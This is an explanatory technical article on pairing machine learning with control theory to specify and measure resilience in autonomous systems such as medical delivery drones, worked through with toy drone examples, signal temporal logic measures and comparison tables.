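# Combining machine learning with control theory to meet resilience goals in autonomous systems

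## Why pair machine learning with control theory?

An autonomous system is a machine or program, such as a delivery drone, a driverless car or a computer that manages its own resources, that senses its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out with little or no human help. Engineers want these systems to be resilient, so that they maintain their essential functions when a part fails, the weather worsens or someone attacks, and recover whatever they lose. Machine learning and control theory both offer tools for this. Machine learning fits models to data and can capture behaviour too complicated to write down as equations. Control theory is the mathematics of feedback, and engineers can use it to prove that a machine and its controller together stay within limits, provided certain assumptions hold.

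Medical delivery is a good example of why someone would want both machine learning and control theory. *They're a world leader in using drones for healthcare* (Tanis, 2026) reports that drones constantly carry medical supplies across Rwanda, whose government has contracted the American robotics company Zipline to deliver emergency blood since 2016. Zipline had made 2.5 million deliveries of all kinds by July 2026, according to *Zipline is launching healthcare drone delivery with Cleveland Clinic* (Popa, 2026).

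Suppose a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, is carrying blood to a hill clinic when a gust pushes it sideways. One motor, worn after months of service, produces less thrust than the controller commands. Someone on the ground is also transmitting fake satellite-navigation signals, so the drone's receiver reports the wrong position.

The gust, the worn motor and the false signal affect a drone in different ways. The gust is a passing outside force. The worn motor changes the drone itself, and the change may stay hidden for a while. In the simulations in *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems* (2026), a quadrotor cannot hover and hold a fixed orientation at the same time once rotor effectiveness falls below a critical level, but it can become unstable before that point during demanding manoeuvres. A drone that hovers well may therefore still fail in a hard turn. The false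 signal does not affect the airframe but corrupts the measurement. Harrison (2026), in *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones*, distinguishes this attack, known as spoofing, from jamming, which can leave a drone with no usable location. A spoofed drone steers the wrong way because it acts on a false location.

### The feedback loop

Control theory describes the drone with a few objects. The state $x_k$ is the list of variables that describe the system at time step $k$: position, velocity, orientation and so on. The dynamics $f$ are the rule by which the state changes. The policy $\pi$, or controller, is the rule that picks the next action $u_k$. With $w_k$ for disturbances such as wind, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write

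$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(x_k).$$

The controller's action changes the drone's state, the sensors measure the new state, and the controller uses that measurement to choose the next action. Together, the drone and its controller form a closed loop, and nearly every guarantee in control theory applies to the whole loop, not to the drone or the controller alone.

A toy drone with a single number for its state is enough to follow the main ideas. Let $x$ be its distance in metres from the centre line of its route, positive to the right. Once a second the controller commands a sideways correction $u$, and the drone moves by $b u$ plus whatever the wind adds:

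$$x_{k+1} = x_k + b\,u_k + w_k.$$

The number $b$ is the effectiveness of the motors and equals 1 when they are healthy. Under the policy $u_k = -0.5\,x_k$, which commands a correction of half the error each second, the closed loop is $x_{k+1} = (1 - b/2)\,x_k + w_k$. In still air, a healthy drone 8 metres off its line will be 4 metres off a second later, then 2, then 1. Feedback can also make the error grow. The policy $u_k = -2.5\,x_k$ overcorrects, turning 8 metres on the right into 12 on the left and then 18 on the right.

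### Stability, Lyapunov functions and invariant sets

An equilibrium $\bar{x}$ is a state at which the closed loop stays put if nothing disturbs it. For the toy drone it is the centre line. The equilibrium is *stable* if, for every start $x_0$ within some radius of it,

$$\|x_k - \bar{x}\| \le \gamma(\|x_0 - \bar{x}\|) \quad \text{for all } k \ge 0,$$

where $\gamma$ is a continuous function that is zero at zero and rises from there. In words: a drone that starts close to its target stays close. It is *asymptotically stable* if the right-hand side is instead $\beta(\|x_0 - \bar{x}\|, k)$, where $\beta$ shrinks to zero as $k$ grows, so that the drone also converges on the target. Outside the radius the definition promises nothing.

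Simulation cannot establish either property, because there are infinitely many starting points. The direct method of the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov gets round this with an energy-like function $V$, which must be small near the target and large far from it (formally, it lies between two increasing functions of the distance). If along the closed loop

$$V(x_{k+1}) - V(x_k) \le -\alpha_3(\|x_k - \bar{x}\|),$$

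with $\alpha_3$ another increasing function that is zero only at zero, then the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. In words: every step burns off some energy, so the state has to settle at the target. For the healthy toy drone in still air, $V = x^2$ will do. The next value is $0.25\,x^2$, a drop of $0.75\,x^2$, and that one line of algebra covers every possible flight.

Wind never stops altogether, though, so a real drone does not settle exactly. The notion that fits is *input-to-state stability*:

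$$\|x_k - \bar{x}\| \le \beta(\|x_0 - \bar{x}\|, k) + \gamma\Big(\sup_{0 \le j < k} \|w_j\|\Big).$$

The effect of a bad start fades, and the remaining error is no larger than a fixed function of the largest disturbance so far. The matching Lyapunov test adds a term $\sigma(\|w_k\|)$ to the right-hand side of the decrease condition, which lets the energy rise by at most that amount.

When the toy drone is healthy, $|x_k| \le 0.5^k |x_0| + 2\max|w|$, so under gusts of up to 1 metre per step it ends up within 2 metres of its line. If wear halves the effectiveness to $b = 0.5$, the multiplier on the wind rises from 2 to 4, and the same gusts can hold the drone 4 metres from its line. At $b = 0$ no finite multiplier exists, and a steady breeze pushes the drone further away at every step.

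The false position signal is worse. Suppose the receiver reports every position 100 metres too far to the right. The policy then commands $-0.5\,(x_k + 100)$, and the drone settles smoothly and stably 100 metres to the left of its route. The receiver reads zero there, so the controller's only measurement shows no error.

The last definition concerns staying inside a region. A set of states $S$ is *forward invariant* if

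$$x_0 \in S \;\Rightarrow\; x_k \in S \quad \text{for all } k \ge 0.$$

A system that starts in an invariant set never leaves it. With gusts of at most 1 metre, the strip within 2 metres of the line is invariant for the healthy toy drone, because the worst next position from the edge is $0.5 \times 2 + 1 = 2$. A Lyapunov function $V$ also gives invariant sets. If $V$ cannot rise anywhere in a region of the form $V \le c$, no trajectory leaves that region.

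Invariance matters because, as Schoellig and colleagues point out, meeting a constraint now does not guarantee meeting it later. A drone flying at fifteen metres a second towards a cliff one metre away has not yet broken a constraint against collisions, but it cannot stop in time. Designers therefore look for an invariant set that lies entirely inside the permitted states. Safety filters, which replace unsafe proposed actions, use the same idea.

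### Robustness, safety and resilience

A system is robust if its performance holds for every disturbance within a stated range. It is safe if it never enters a forbidden state. It is resilient if it keeps its critical functions through a perturbation or regains those it lost, where a perturbation is any event that pushes the system off its intended behaviour. A drone can have any one of these properties without the other two, though people often confuse them.

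A controller might provably hold a drone within two metres of its route in any wind up to twelve metres a second, but if a crane went up on that route last week, the drone will fly into it. The controller is robust to wind, but that doesn't make the drone safe. Nor is the drone resilient if its software has no response to a failed motor. The Physical Intelligence Team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory notes in *Physical AI* (2026) that a stable robot may likewise go through an obstacle on the way to its goal.

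Software that keeps a drone on its pad whenever a reading looks odd provides safety but little else. The drone doesn't hit anything or stray off course, but a light gust ends the day's deliveries. A drone with only resilience might be blown off course by a gust well within its rated range, cross the forbidden airspace over an airfield, then replan and deliver blood to the clinic twenty minutes late.

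Why not simply make the drone robust to everything? Chamon, Amice and colleagues (2020), in *Resilient Control*, give the standard answer. A plan that works under every contingency tends to perform poorly even on a good day, and in extreme cases no such plan exists. They call robust systems "hard to break" and resilient ones "easy to fix", and they make the difference exact. In the worst-case robust problem, a designer picks the plan $z$ with the lowest cost $J(z)$ that satisfies every requirement under every possible disruption $\xi$:

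$$g_i(z, \xi) \le 0.$$

In the resilient problem, the zero becomes an allowance $s_i(\xi)$ that depends on the disruption. If a motor fails, for example, the plan may let the vehicle arrive late or fly lower. Each allowance carries a penalty, and less likely disruptions permit larger departures from the requirements. Chamon and colleagues prove that the robust and resilient problems optimise different things, so making a system more robust does not automatically make it more resilient, or vice versa. They acknowledge that their method may loosen a requirement under a mild disturbance even when it could have been met, and say that robustness may be the only sensible choice for critical requirements.

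Other papers distinguish robustness from resilience differently. *Multi-Agent Learning for Resilient Distributed Control Systems* (2022) divides events by likelihood and severity, assigning frequent ones such as thermal noise to robust design and rare, severe ones to resilient mechanisms. *Set-based Optimal, Robust, and Resilient Control with Applications to Autonomous Precision Landing* (2025) bases the distinction on when decisions happen. Robust control characterises known disturbances and fixes the controller offline, whereas resilient control has to choose a backup manoeuvre in real time after an unmodelled event. *Dynamic Games for Secure and Resilient Control System Design* (2019) treats resilience purely as the ability to recover online once robustness and security have failed.

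All of these boundaries depend on the design. Losing a rotor is an unforeseen fault unless the engineer has planned for it and included it in the disturbance set. Calling a drone "resilient" therefore means little until someone specifies the perturbations and the functions the drone must maintain despite them. Formal measures of resilience are used to specify both.

### What each discipline lacks alone

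Schoellig and colleagues tabulate the main families of learning-based control and the closed-loop guarantees each can give. For model-free reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error without a model of the dynamics, they list "none intrinsic". Such policies have controlled complex systems with many variables that older methods cannot, but the training procedure itself does not guarantee that the closed loop is stable or that the drone stays out of forbidden states.

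Learning a model of the dynamics first does not remove the problem, because a model that predicts its data accurately can still yield a bad controller. In the toy drone example, a learning algorithm might estimate the effectiveness $b$ from records of calm flights. On those flights the drone stayed almost exactly on its line and the corrections were close to zero, so the records contain almost no information about $b$. An estimate of 0.2 predicts them nearly as well as the true value of 1. A designer who trusts this estimate and wants to cancel the whole error in one step will choose $u_k = -5\,x_k$. On the real drone, each error then becomes four times as large, on the opposite side, until the drone is lost.

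The general problem is well known in adaptive control, the branch of control theory that adjusts a controller's parameters during operation. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that holds a constant pose and so learns almost nothing about how its joints affect one another, and warns that low prediction loss does not guarantee stability. Deliberately shaking the machine produces better data, but it may conflict with comfort or safety, and would certainly be unsuitable when the cargo is blood. The same monograph notes that a learned model may do well in familiar conditions but extrapolate poorly after a change of payload. Having a neural network learn the Lyapunov function as well does not help unless someone checks that the decrease condition holds throughout a stated region, not only at the training points.

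Control theory has the opposite gap, because its proofs start from a model $f$ and a set of possible disturbances but don't supply either. The toy policy $u_k = -0.5\,x_k$ is stable for every $b$ between 0 and 4, which is a wide range, but someone has to know that $b$ lies within it. Nobody has equations that good for a real quadrotor flying among hills with a half-worn propeller and a shifting load. An engineer can keep the proof valid by assuming a very wide range of disturbances, but the controller then performs worse. *Physical AI* points out that too much caution is itself a hazard when it keeps a vehicle from swerving fast enough to avoid a collision. A guarantee proved for continuous time may also fail in implementation because of slow sampling, communication delay or errors in estimating the state.

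Control theory can account for a learned model's mistakes if the model comes with a model error bound, a limit on how far it can be from the true system. In their treatment of robust stability, Schoellig and colleagues put model error into the same term $w$ as the wind, so both count as disturbances. If a learned model of the healthy toy drone is wrong by at most 0.2 metres per step, adding that to gusts of 1 metre gives a worst disturbance of 1.2 metres. The drone then ends up within 2.4 metres of its line instead of 2. A more accurate model would add less to that distance.

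This is elegant, but it relies heavily on the 0.2 bound. If that figure came from flights with four good motors, wear can make it false without changing anything in the written proof. From my reading of the literature, I think the whole approach depends mainly on how far anyone can trust a bound that comes from data.

### Where the proposal comes from

Control engineers have long used data to fill in unknown models, and researchers were combining control with modern machine learning before anyone tied the combination to resilience. The proposal to use it for resilience grew out of the Grand Challenges in Resilience Workshop, which the US National Science Foundation sponsored at Purdue University on 19–21 March 2019. Sixteen researchers developed the workshop's discussions into a vision paper, *Grand Challenges in Resilience* (Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019). The journal version by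 Bagchi and colleagues appeared in July 2020.

The paper sorts perturbations into three classes: natural failures of hardware or software, including bugs, ageing and planned downtime; failures that an attacker causes; and unexpected inputs from the physical world or from people. The delivery drone's worn motor, false signal and gust are examples of the three classes, in that order. Medical delivery drones are one of the paper's two motivating cases, though it focuses more on fleets that must coordinate than on a single drone. A perturbation that the system does not handle causes either a hard failure, such as a crash or a hang, or a soft one, such as a missed deadline.

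The paper divides resilience into two kinds. Resilience by design is built in before the system runs, so that it can withstand a large set of quantifiable perturbations. Resilience by reaction works at runtime and lets the system "bounce back" quickly after a failure. The paper acknowledges that the two overlap, since a designer can build in the reaction, as with a drone's backup landing routine.

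The paper lists "Specification of high-level resilience goals for autonomous systems" and "ML + Control Theory to achieve these goals" among the approaches to resilience by reaction. It marks both as nascent, which it defines as having little work so far, growing interest and some early promising results. The label seems to apply to using the combination for resilience goals, not to the combination itself. Learning-based control already had yearly sessions at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, a leading meeting in the field. These began in 2016 and have since grown to 30 sessions and 182 papers, by the count of Schoellig and colleagues.

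Bagchi and colleagues argue for the pairing in only a few paragraphs, starting with Samsung's Galaxy S9 phone, which had hand-written rules for when to change the processor's speed and when to move work between fast and efficient cores. On the S9+, which had an improved processor design, rules tuned for the S9 gave lower performance and shorter battery life. They conclude that expert rules of thumb are fragile, and that a system should instead work towards explicit goals. These would include constraints, which it must respect, and objectives, which it maximises or minimises within those constraints. To translate measurements into settings, they propose using both fields, because machine learning is well suited to capturing the complicated trade-offs among many adjustable components and competing goals, and control theory to ensuring that the constraints hold. They cite an earlier resource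 manager, CALOREE, as evidence that the two work together.

This argument is persuasive for computers, because feedback corrects errors after they occur and a phone that misses a deadline can recover a moment later. A drone that has hit the ground cannot recover, so for a drone "ensuring the constraints hold" has to mean keeping to them along the whole path, not just returning to the target after a miss. The vision paper does not discuss this difference.

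Seven years after the workshop, Bagchi, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed resilience in cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. Their survey, *Digital Guardians*, defines resilience as the ability to maintain critical functions and safety in the face of adverse events. These events include the failures and attacks covered in the earlier paper, as well as environmental disruptions and unintended interactions between people and machines. They require a system to withstand, recover from and adapt to these events, and they treat resilience as a property of the whole system, including its users, rather than of any single component.

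This definition includes safety, so the drone that crossed the airfield and still delivered its blood would not count as resilient. That standard is stricter than recovery alone, and sensible for anything that flies over people. The 2026 survey also differs from the 2019 vision paper on which perturbations a design should handle. The vision paper calls for designs that withstand a large set of *quantifiable* perturbations, which is the kind of set a proof needs. The survey adds perturbations beyond any fault model the designers specified, and no theorem about a bounded $w$ covers those. For such cases, the survey proposes "just good enough" recovery, which keeps the safety-critical or security-critical functions going and lets the rest lapse. The quadrotor with a failing motor and an unreliable position estimate might abandon its trip to the clinic and land slowly in an empty field.

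## What must a resilience goal state, and how is it measured?

A resilience goal is a checkable statement of which behaviour a system must keep or regain, how soon, for how long and under which perturbations. "The drone shall cope with gusts" does not qualify, because no flight record could show it to be false. If a drone lands safely in an empty field instead of reaching the clinic, whether it met its resilience goal depends on what its operator wrote down beforehand.

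A complete goal has six parts. For the toy drone, they might be:

- the function to keep: flying within 2 metres of the centre line
- the perturbations covered: a one-second gust that pushes the drone up to 4 metres sideways, at most once a minute, with all motors healthy
- the tolerated loss: the drone may leave the 2-metre strip but may never stray more than 5 metres
- the recovery deadline: back inside the strip within 3 seconds
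- how long the recovery must last: at least 10 seconds
- the required probability: 99 gusts out of 100

If any part is missing, a bad design can satisfy the goal. Without the fifth part, a drone that overshoots and crosses the strip at speed counts as recovered. Without the third, the drone could fly across an airfield and still meet the goal, as long as it came back. The probability also needs a unit, such as per gust or per hour. A drone that has a 99% chance of handling each gust, and meets sixty independent gusts in an hour, has only about a 55% chance of handling them all. How people choose these numbers and rank competing goals is a separate problem. Each measure below scores some of the six parts and takes the others as given.

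### Signal temporal logic

Engineers who want a computer to check a goal often write it in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about how measured quantities behave over time. Its simplest statements compare a measurement with a number, as in $|x| \le 2$. Larger statements combine these with "not", "and" and "until", and attach a time window to each temporal operator. Two short examples, with time in seconds, are

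$$G_{[0,60]}\,(|x| \le 2) \qquad \text{and} \qquad F_{[0,3]}\,(|x| \le 2).$$

$G$ means "always" and $F$ means "eventually". The left formula is true if the drone stays within 2 metres of its line for the whole next minute, and the right one is true if the drone is within 2 metres of its line at some moment in the next 3 seconds.

STL formulas also have a numerical score, called robustness. A positive score means the formula holds. For the "always" formula, the score is the smallest value of $2 - |x|$ during the minute. A drone that strays at most 1.4 metres scores 0.6, and one that strays as far as 2.5 metres scores −0.5.

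Neither formula describes resilience. The "always" formula is false both for a drone that a gust pushes out of the strip for one second and for a drone that never returns. The "eventually" formula is true even for a drone that flies straight through the strip and out the other side. Nesting them, as in $G_{[0,60]}F_{[0,3]}(|x| \le 2)$, requires the drone to keep coming back but lets it leave again immediately.

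### Recoverability and durability

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, combine a deadline and a duration in one formula. For any STL requirement $\varphi$, they define

$$R_{\alpha,\beta}(\varphi) \;\equiv\; \neg\varphi \; U_{[0,\alpha]} \; G_{[0,\beta)}\,\varphi,$$

where $\neg$ means "not" and $U$ means "until". In words: the requirement is broken until some moment no later than $\alpha$, and from that moment it holds for at least $\beta$. They call the first property recoverability and the second durability. Their motivating example is a driverless car that a neighbouring vehicle sometimes crowds out of its lane. A rule against ever leaving the lane is unrealistic for such a car, but it should get back promptly and then stay there.

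A yes-or-no answer does not show how close the system came, so they also define a score. Let $t_{rec}$ be the time until the requirement first holds and $t_{dur}$ the time for which it then goes on holding. The score is a pair of margins:

$$(rec,\, dur) = (\alpha - t_{rec},\; t_{dur} - \beta).$$

A positive margin is time to spare, and a negative one is the amount by which the system missed the bound.

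Suppose $\alpha = 3$ seconds, $\beta = 10$ seconds, and a gust pushes two drones out of their strips at time zero. Drone A returns after 2 seconds and stays inside for 11, so it scores $(3-2,\ 11-10) = (1, 1)$. Drone B returns after 4 seconds and stays inside for 12, so it scores $(-1, 2)$.

Chen and colleagues compare pairs by the signs of their margins before the sizes. Each positive margin counts as +1, each negative one as −1 and a margin of exactly zero as 0. Drone A's recovery and durability margins are both 1, so its total is 2. Drone B's are −1 and 2, so its total is 0 and A ranks higher. If two totals are equal, Pareto dominance, the usual way to compare pairs, decides. Under it, one pair beats another if it is at least as good on both margins and better on one. If neither pair dominates, both stay on the list. Pareto dominance alone would treat A and B as equals, because each has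 one better margin. That would contradict the goal, since A met both bounds and B recovered a second late.

This ordering makes the bounds very strict. A drone scoring (1, 1) outranks one scoring (−1, 1000), which recovered one second late but then flew perfectly for a quarter of an hour. That ranking is right if the drone would reach a crane in the fourth second, but hard to defend if someone chose the 3-second limit arbitrarily.

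The formula also applies only to the first return. Suppose a drone returns to the strip after 1 second, leaves at 2 seconds, and returns for good at 3 seconds. The common "stability" formula $F_{[0,3]}G_{[0,10)}\varphi$ is true of that flight because some return within the deadline lasted, but $R_{3,10}(\varphi)$ is false because the first return did not. To cover every breach during a flight, an engineer writes $G_I\,R_{\alpha,\beta}(\varphi)$, which scores the worst recovery in the window $I$. The result can be a set of pairs, because two bad recoveries may be bad in different ways.

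The placement of "always" in a requirement can greatly change the measured recovery time. Chen and colleagues simulated a quadrotor dropping packages on two rooftops over 130 seconds, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both set to 4 seconds. The load made it climb in an unsteady spiral, and it repeatedly came closer than 1.5 metres to a building. When they scored each breach separately, the slowest recovery took 4.25 seconds, which was 0.25 seconds too long. When they put the "always" inside $R$, the requirement became "clear of buildings from now on", which was true only after the last breach, so the measured recovery time for the same flight was 77.3 seconds.

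The end of a recording can distort the score too. The simulated drone never broke its 120-metre height limit, yet its worst-case score for height was (4, −4). That score comes from the final instant, when no recorded time was left to show durability. Anyone comparing systems this way should stop scoring at least $\beta$ seconds before the log ends.

### A controller that plans for the score

A score for evaluating past flights can also be used as a controller's target for future flights. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Paoletti and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller called ResilienC that tries to maximise both margins. It uses model predictive control, planning a sequence of actions over a fixed horizon, carrying out only the first, then measuring the new state and planning again.

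For each planned time step, a binary variable records whether the requirement holds. Counters that run backwards from the end of the horizon turn these variables into $t_{rec}$ and $t_{dur}$. The optimiser then finds the plan with the greatest durability among those whose recovery margin reaches some minimum, raises the minimum, and repeats until no plan qualifies. If the dynamics are linear, this yields the full list of best trade-offs. A separate rule picks one plan from the list, such as the one with the fastest recovery or the greatest durability.

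In the first case study, a simulated car travelling at 10 metres a second started outside its lane. It had to recover within 1.8 seconds and then stay in its lane for at least 2.5 seconds. The best plans scored (−0.2, 1.5), (0.1, −2.2) and (0.2, −2.3). The plan with the gentlest return, which scored (−0.2, 1.5), met the lane requirement 0.2 seconds late and kept to it until the horizon ended. The most aggressive plan, which scored (0.2, −2.3), met the deadline but overshot and broke the requirement again 0.2 seconds later. In the second study, two battery-powered robots had to deliver packages on time without running low. The best scores, in time steps, were (−4, 4), (−3, 1) and (9, −5). Recharging before the deliveries made recovery late but lasting, while skipping a recharge made it early but brief.

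None of these six plans met both bounds. Any plan that did would have outranked all the others, so if the lists are complete, both goals were impossible to meet from those starting points, which is useful to know before a flight. The lane-keeping list may not be quite complete, though, because the car scored (0.3, −2.1) when it drove under the rule that prefers fast recovery, beating two of the three plans on both margins.

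Computing time limits the method. Choosing one action took an average of 78 milliseconds for the car, just within its 100-millisecond time step, but 11.5 seconds for the delivery robots, which had the same time step. Chen and colleagues suggest training a neural network to imitate the slow controller, using examples the controller generates. They expect the network to be orders of magnitude faster, but it would not automatically have the optimiser's guarantee.

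The planning model also contains no disturbance term. ResilienC replans after a gust, and its score describes one trajectory at a time. The pair (1, 1) does not show how strong the gust was or whether a slightly stronger one would have brought the drone down.

### The largest tolerable disturbance

Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani (2024), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems*, measure exactly that. They fix a specification $\psi$ and a starting state $x$, and ask how large the disturbances can become before some trajectory breaks the specification. If $\xi(x, \varepsilon)$ is the set of all trajectories from $x$ with a disturbance of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the resilience is

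$$g_\psi(x) = \sup\{\varepsilon \ge 0 : \text{every trajectory in } \xi(x,\varepsilon) \text{ satisfies } \psi\}.$$

It is zero if even the undisturbed trajectory fails.

The healthy toy drone, with $x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k + w_k$, is easy to work out by hand. Let it start on its line, and require $|x| \le 1$ for three steps. The worst case is three gusts of full strength in the same direction:

$$|x_1| \le \varepsilon, \qquad |x_2| \le 0.5\,\varepsilon + \varepsilon = 1.5\,\varepsilon, \qquad |x_3| \le 0.75\,\varepsilon + \varepsilon = 1.75\,\varepsilon.$$

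The requirement holds for every possible wind if $1.75\,\varepsilon \le 1$, so the resilience is $1/1.75$, or about 0.57 metres per step. If wear halves the motors' effectiveness, the drone's dynamics become $x_{k+1} = 0.75\,x_k + w_k$, the worst case rises to $2.31\,\varepsilon$, and the resilience falls to 0.43.

STL robustness computed from the undisturbed flight would miss this wear, because in still air both drones stay on the line throughout and have a robustness of 1. Saoud and colleagues stress that robustness adds a margin around a finished trajectory, whereas their measure feeds the disturbance through the dynamics, where it can build up from one step to the next.

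A learned model's error counts against the same allowance, so an error of up to 0.2 metres per step would leave 0.37 metres for the wind.

For linear systems and requirements written as linear inequalities, Saoud and colleagues use Farkas' lemma, a classical result, to replace the condition that a requirement hold for every disturbance with a finite optimisation problem. Two properties make larger specifications manageable. The resilience for "$\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$" is the smaller of the two separate values. For a linear system with a convex specification, where any weighted average of two acceptable trajectories is also acceptable, the resilience over a whole box of starting states is the smallest value at its corners.

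Goals joined by "or" are less convenient. In one example, the undisturbed state lands exactly on the border between two target boxes. The goal of reaching one particular box has zero resilience, because the slightest disturbance could push the state into the other. The goal of reaching one box or the other has a resilience of 0.5.

In one example, a ring of nine rooms had to cool from 24–25 °C to 21–22 °C in exactly three steps without leaving a permitted range. By this measure, the outside temperature could vary by up to 2.23 °C in either direction before some trajectory failed. Resilience is harder to measure in nonlinear systems. For a car following another at a set distance, a quick method based on linear bounds gave a resilience of 0.0042. A slower search, using a solver that handles nonlinear equations directly, gave 0.0121, nearly three times as much. An engineer who used only the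 quick method would have rejected conditions that the car could handle.

### Choosing the controller as well

All of this assumes a fixed controller. In *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications*, Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2025) search for the controller settings and the largest tolerable disturbance together. In the toy case, the healthy drone follows $x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k + w_k$. If the designer chooses the feedback $u_k = -x_k$, which cancels the whole error at each step, then $x_{k+1} = w_k$ and the resilience rises from 0.57 to 1. No controller can do better, because the first gust moves the drone before any correction can act.

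Ait Si and colleagues convert the search exactly into an optimisation problem with polynomial constraints when the system and its feedback are linear and the requirements confine the state to a straight-edged region at each step. The conversion assumes unlimited inputs, so a real drone whose motors cannot cancel 1 metre of error in one second would not achieve the toy example's result. Their solver, Ipopt, can also stop at a solution that is only locally optimal.

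In a test of the method, a simulated robot had to be in one region at step 2 and in another from step 4 to step 6. The computed disturbance limit was 0.0686. All 100 trajectories with random disturbances below this limit met the specification, and a trajectory with larger disturbances missed the first region.

If the system is nonlinear or its inputs have limits, they sample instead. The optimiser finds the largest disturbance size and a controller that work for a finite number of random disturbance sequences, and a theorem then bounds the probability that a new sequence would cause a failure. For a car-following problem the results at 99% confidence were:

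| Sampled sequences | Disturbance size found | Bound on failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.039 | 85.1% |
| 100 | 0.0367 | 20.2% |
| 500 | 0.0305 | 4.6% |

More samples gave a smaller tolerable disturbance and much more reason to trust it. But a failure probability below 4.6% is a weaker claim than one about "every trajectory", and it applies only to disturbances drawn from the distribution the engineers sampled. In the toy example, the dangerous wind is three near-maximum gusts in the same direction. If gusts are uniformly random, all three come within 10% of the maximum in the same direction about once in 4,000 tries, but an attacker could produce that sequence every time.

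### Losing control of an actuator

A motor that starts working against the drone can push as hard as the healthy ones, so a single bound on outside disturbances describes it poorly. *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems* (Bouvier, Xu and Ornik, 2021) calls this malfunction loss of control authority. Some actuators start producing arbitrary outputs anywhere in their range, and the controller can read these outputs but not command them.

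A system is resilient in their sense if it can still reach every target, whatever the faulty actuators do. It may take much longer, so they compare two times. $T_N$ is the shortest time to cover a displacement $d$ when everything works. $T_M$ is the shortest time when the faulty actuators behave in the way that delays arrival most. The measure is the worst ratio over all displacements:

$$r_q = \inf_{d} \frac{T_N(d)}{T_M(d)}.$$

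A value of 1 means that the malfunction costs no time.

A craft with three thrusters, each able to add up to 1 metre a second in either direction, can travel along a line at 3 metres a second. If one thruster malfunctions and pushes backwards at full power, the other two must use 1 of their 2 metres a second to cancel it. The craft then travels at 1 metre a second, so $r_q = 1/3$. If the craft had only two thrusters, the healthy one could cancel the faulty one but not move the craft forward. A second thruster is therefore an adequate spare if the first stops working, but not if it fires out of control.

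This example is driftless, meaning that the craft stays where it is when the thrusters are off. *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2022) extends the theory to linear systems that also move on their own. An incident on the International Space Station motivated the work. After the Nauka module docked, a software failure fired its thrusters, and the station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes. Other thrusters pushed back until Nauka ran out of fuel.

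Bouvier and Ornik take the full range of control the working actuators can produce and subtract what they need to cancel the worst faulty output. If some control remains in every direction, the system can return to its target from any state exactly when it does not diverge exponentially without control. In a fighter jet model, the working actuators could compensate for the loss of any single actuator except the two that steer the engine's thrust. But the model is unstable without control, so the jet is not resilient from every state. Close to its normal flight condition, it could still change its roll rate by up to 1.2 radians per second within 0.2 seconds after losing control of one wing surface.

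They also worked through a building example in which an office worker opens a door and window at will, overriding the climate controller. From one starting temperature, cooling three rooms took up to 110.5 seconds instead of 42.5, or 2.6 times as long. Their formula guarantees at most a sixfold slowdown from any starting temperature. It is cautious, since it allowed a factor of 3.8 for the start where the worst case was 2.6.

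The theory assumes that sensors report what every actuator is doing in real time. This is a strong assumption in an attack, because someone who takes over a motor may also be able to falsify its readings. Extensions to nonlinear systems are recent. *Approximate Energetic Resilience of Nonlinear Systems under Partial Loss of Control Authority* (2025) measures resilience by energy instead of time, starting from the least control energy needed to reach the target at a fixed time. *Finite-time Reachability for Constrained, Partially Uncontrolled Nonlinear Systems* (2026) gives a control method that respects actuator limits and tests it on a simulated fighter jet that loses control of one input.

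### Area under the performance curve

People who run power grids, water systems and transport networks usually care about total service lost. Let $Q(t)$ be the fraction of normal service available at time $t$, equal to 1 on an ordinary day. After a disruption at $t_0$, with full service restored by $t_1$, the loss is the area between the curve and its normal level:

$$L = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \big(1 - Q(t)\big)\,dt.$$

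If a storm grounds half of a delivery fleet and the drones return to service at a steady rate over four hours, the area is a triangle and $L = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 \times 4 = 1$ hour of full service. Some analysts instead report the average of $Q$ over a fixed period, which is the area under the curve divided by the period's length. For the same disruption, a longer period gives a higher average.

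The integral combines depth and duration, which makes it easy to put a cost on. But it can give very different events the same value. A total outage of one hour has the same $L$ as a 10% shortfall lasting ten hours, although the difference would matter to a hospital waiting for blood. Very short failures barely change $L$, since a total outage of one millisecond adds only a thousandth of a second. Yet Farooq and Zhu (2026), in *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks*, warn that even interruptions of milliseconds can be catastrophic for applications needing ultra-reliable, low-delay connections.

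### When the measures disagree

These measures can rank two systems in opposite orders. Let a light drone follow $x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k + w_k$, as before, and a heavy one follow $x_{k+1} = 0.9\,x_k + 0.4\,w_k$. A gust moves the heavy drone only 40% as far, but it corrects only a tenth of its error each second. Both drones must stay within 1 metre of the line.

Over three steps from the centre, the heavy drone's worst case is $0.4\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.81)\,\varepsilon = 1.084\,\varepsilon$, so it tolerates gusts of up to 0.92, compared with 0.57 for the light drone. If a single gust of strength 4 hits both in otherwise still air, the light drone moves 4 metres off its line and takes 2 seconds to come back within 1 metre of it. The heavy drone moves only 1.6 metres but takes 5 seconds to come back within the same distance. The table below gives the measures for $\alpha = 3$, $\beta = 10$ and a record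 that ends 20 seconds after the gust. The last row adds up, second by second, how far each drone was outside its strip, as a simple version of the performance-curve area.

| Measure | Light drone | Heavy drone | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest tolerable gust over 3 seconds | 0.57 | 0.92 | Heavy |
| Recovery and durability margins | (1, 8) | (−2, 5) | Light |
| Total excursion, in metre-seconds | 4.0 | 1.6 | Heavy |

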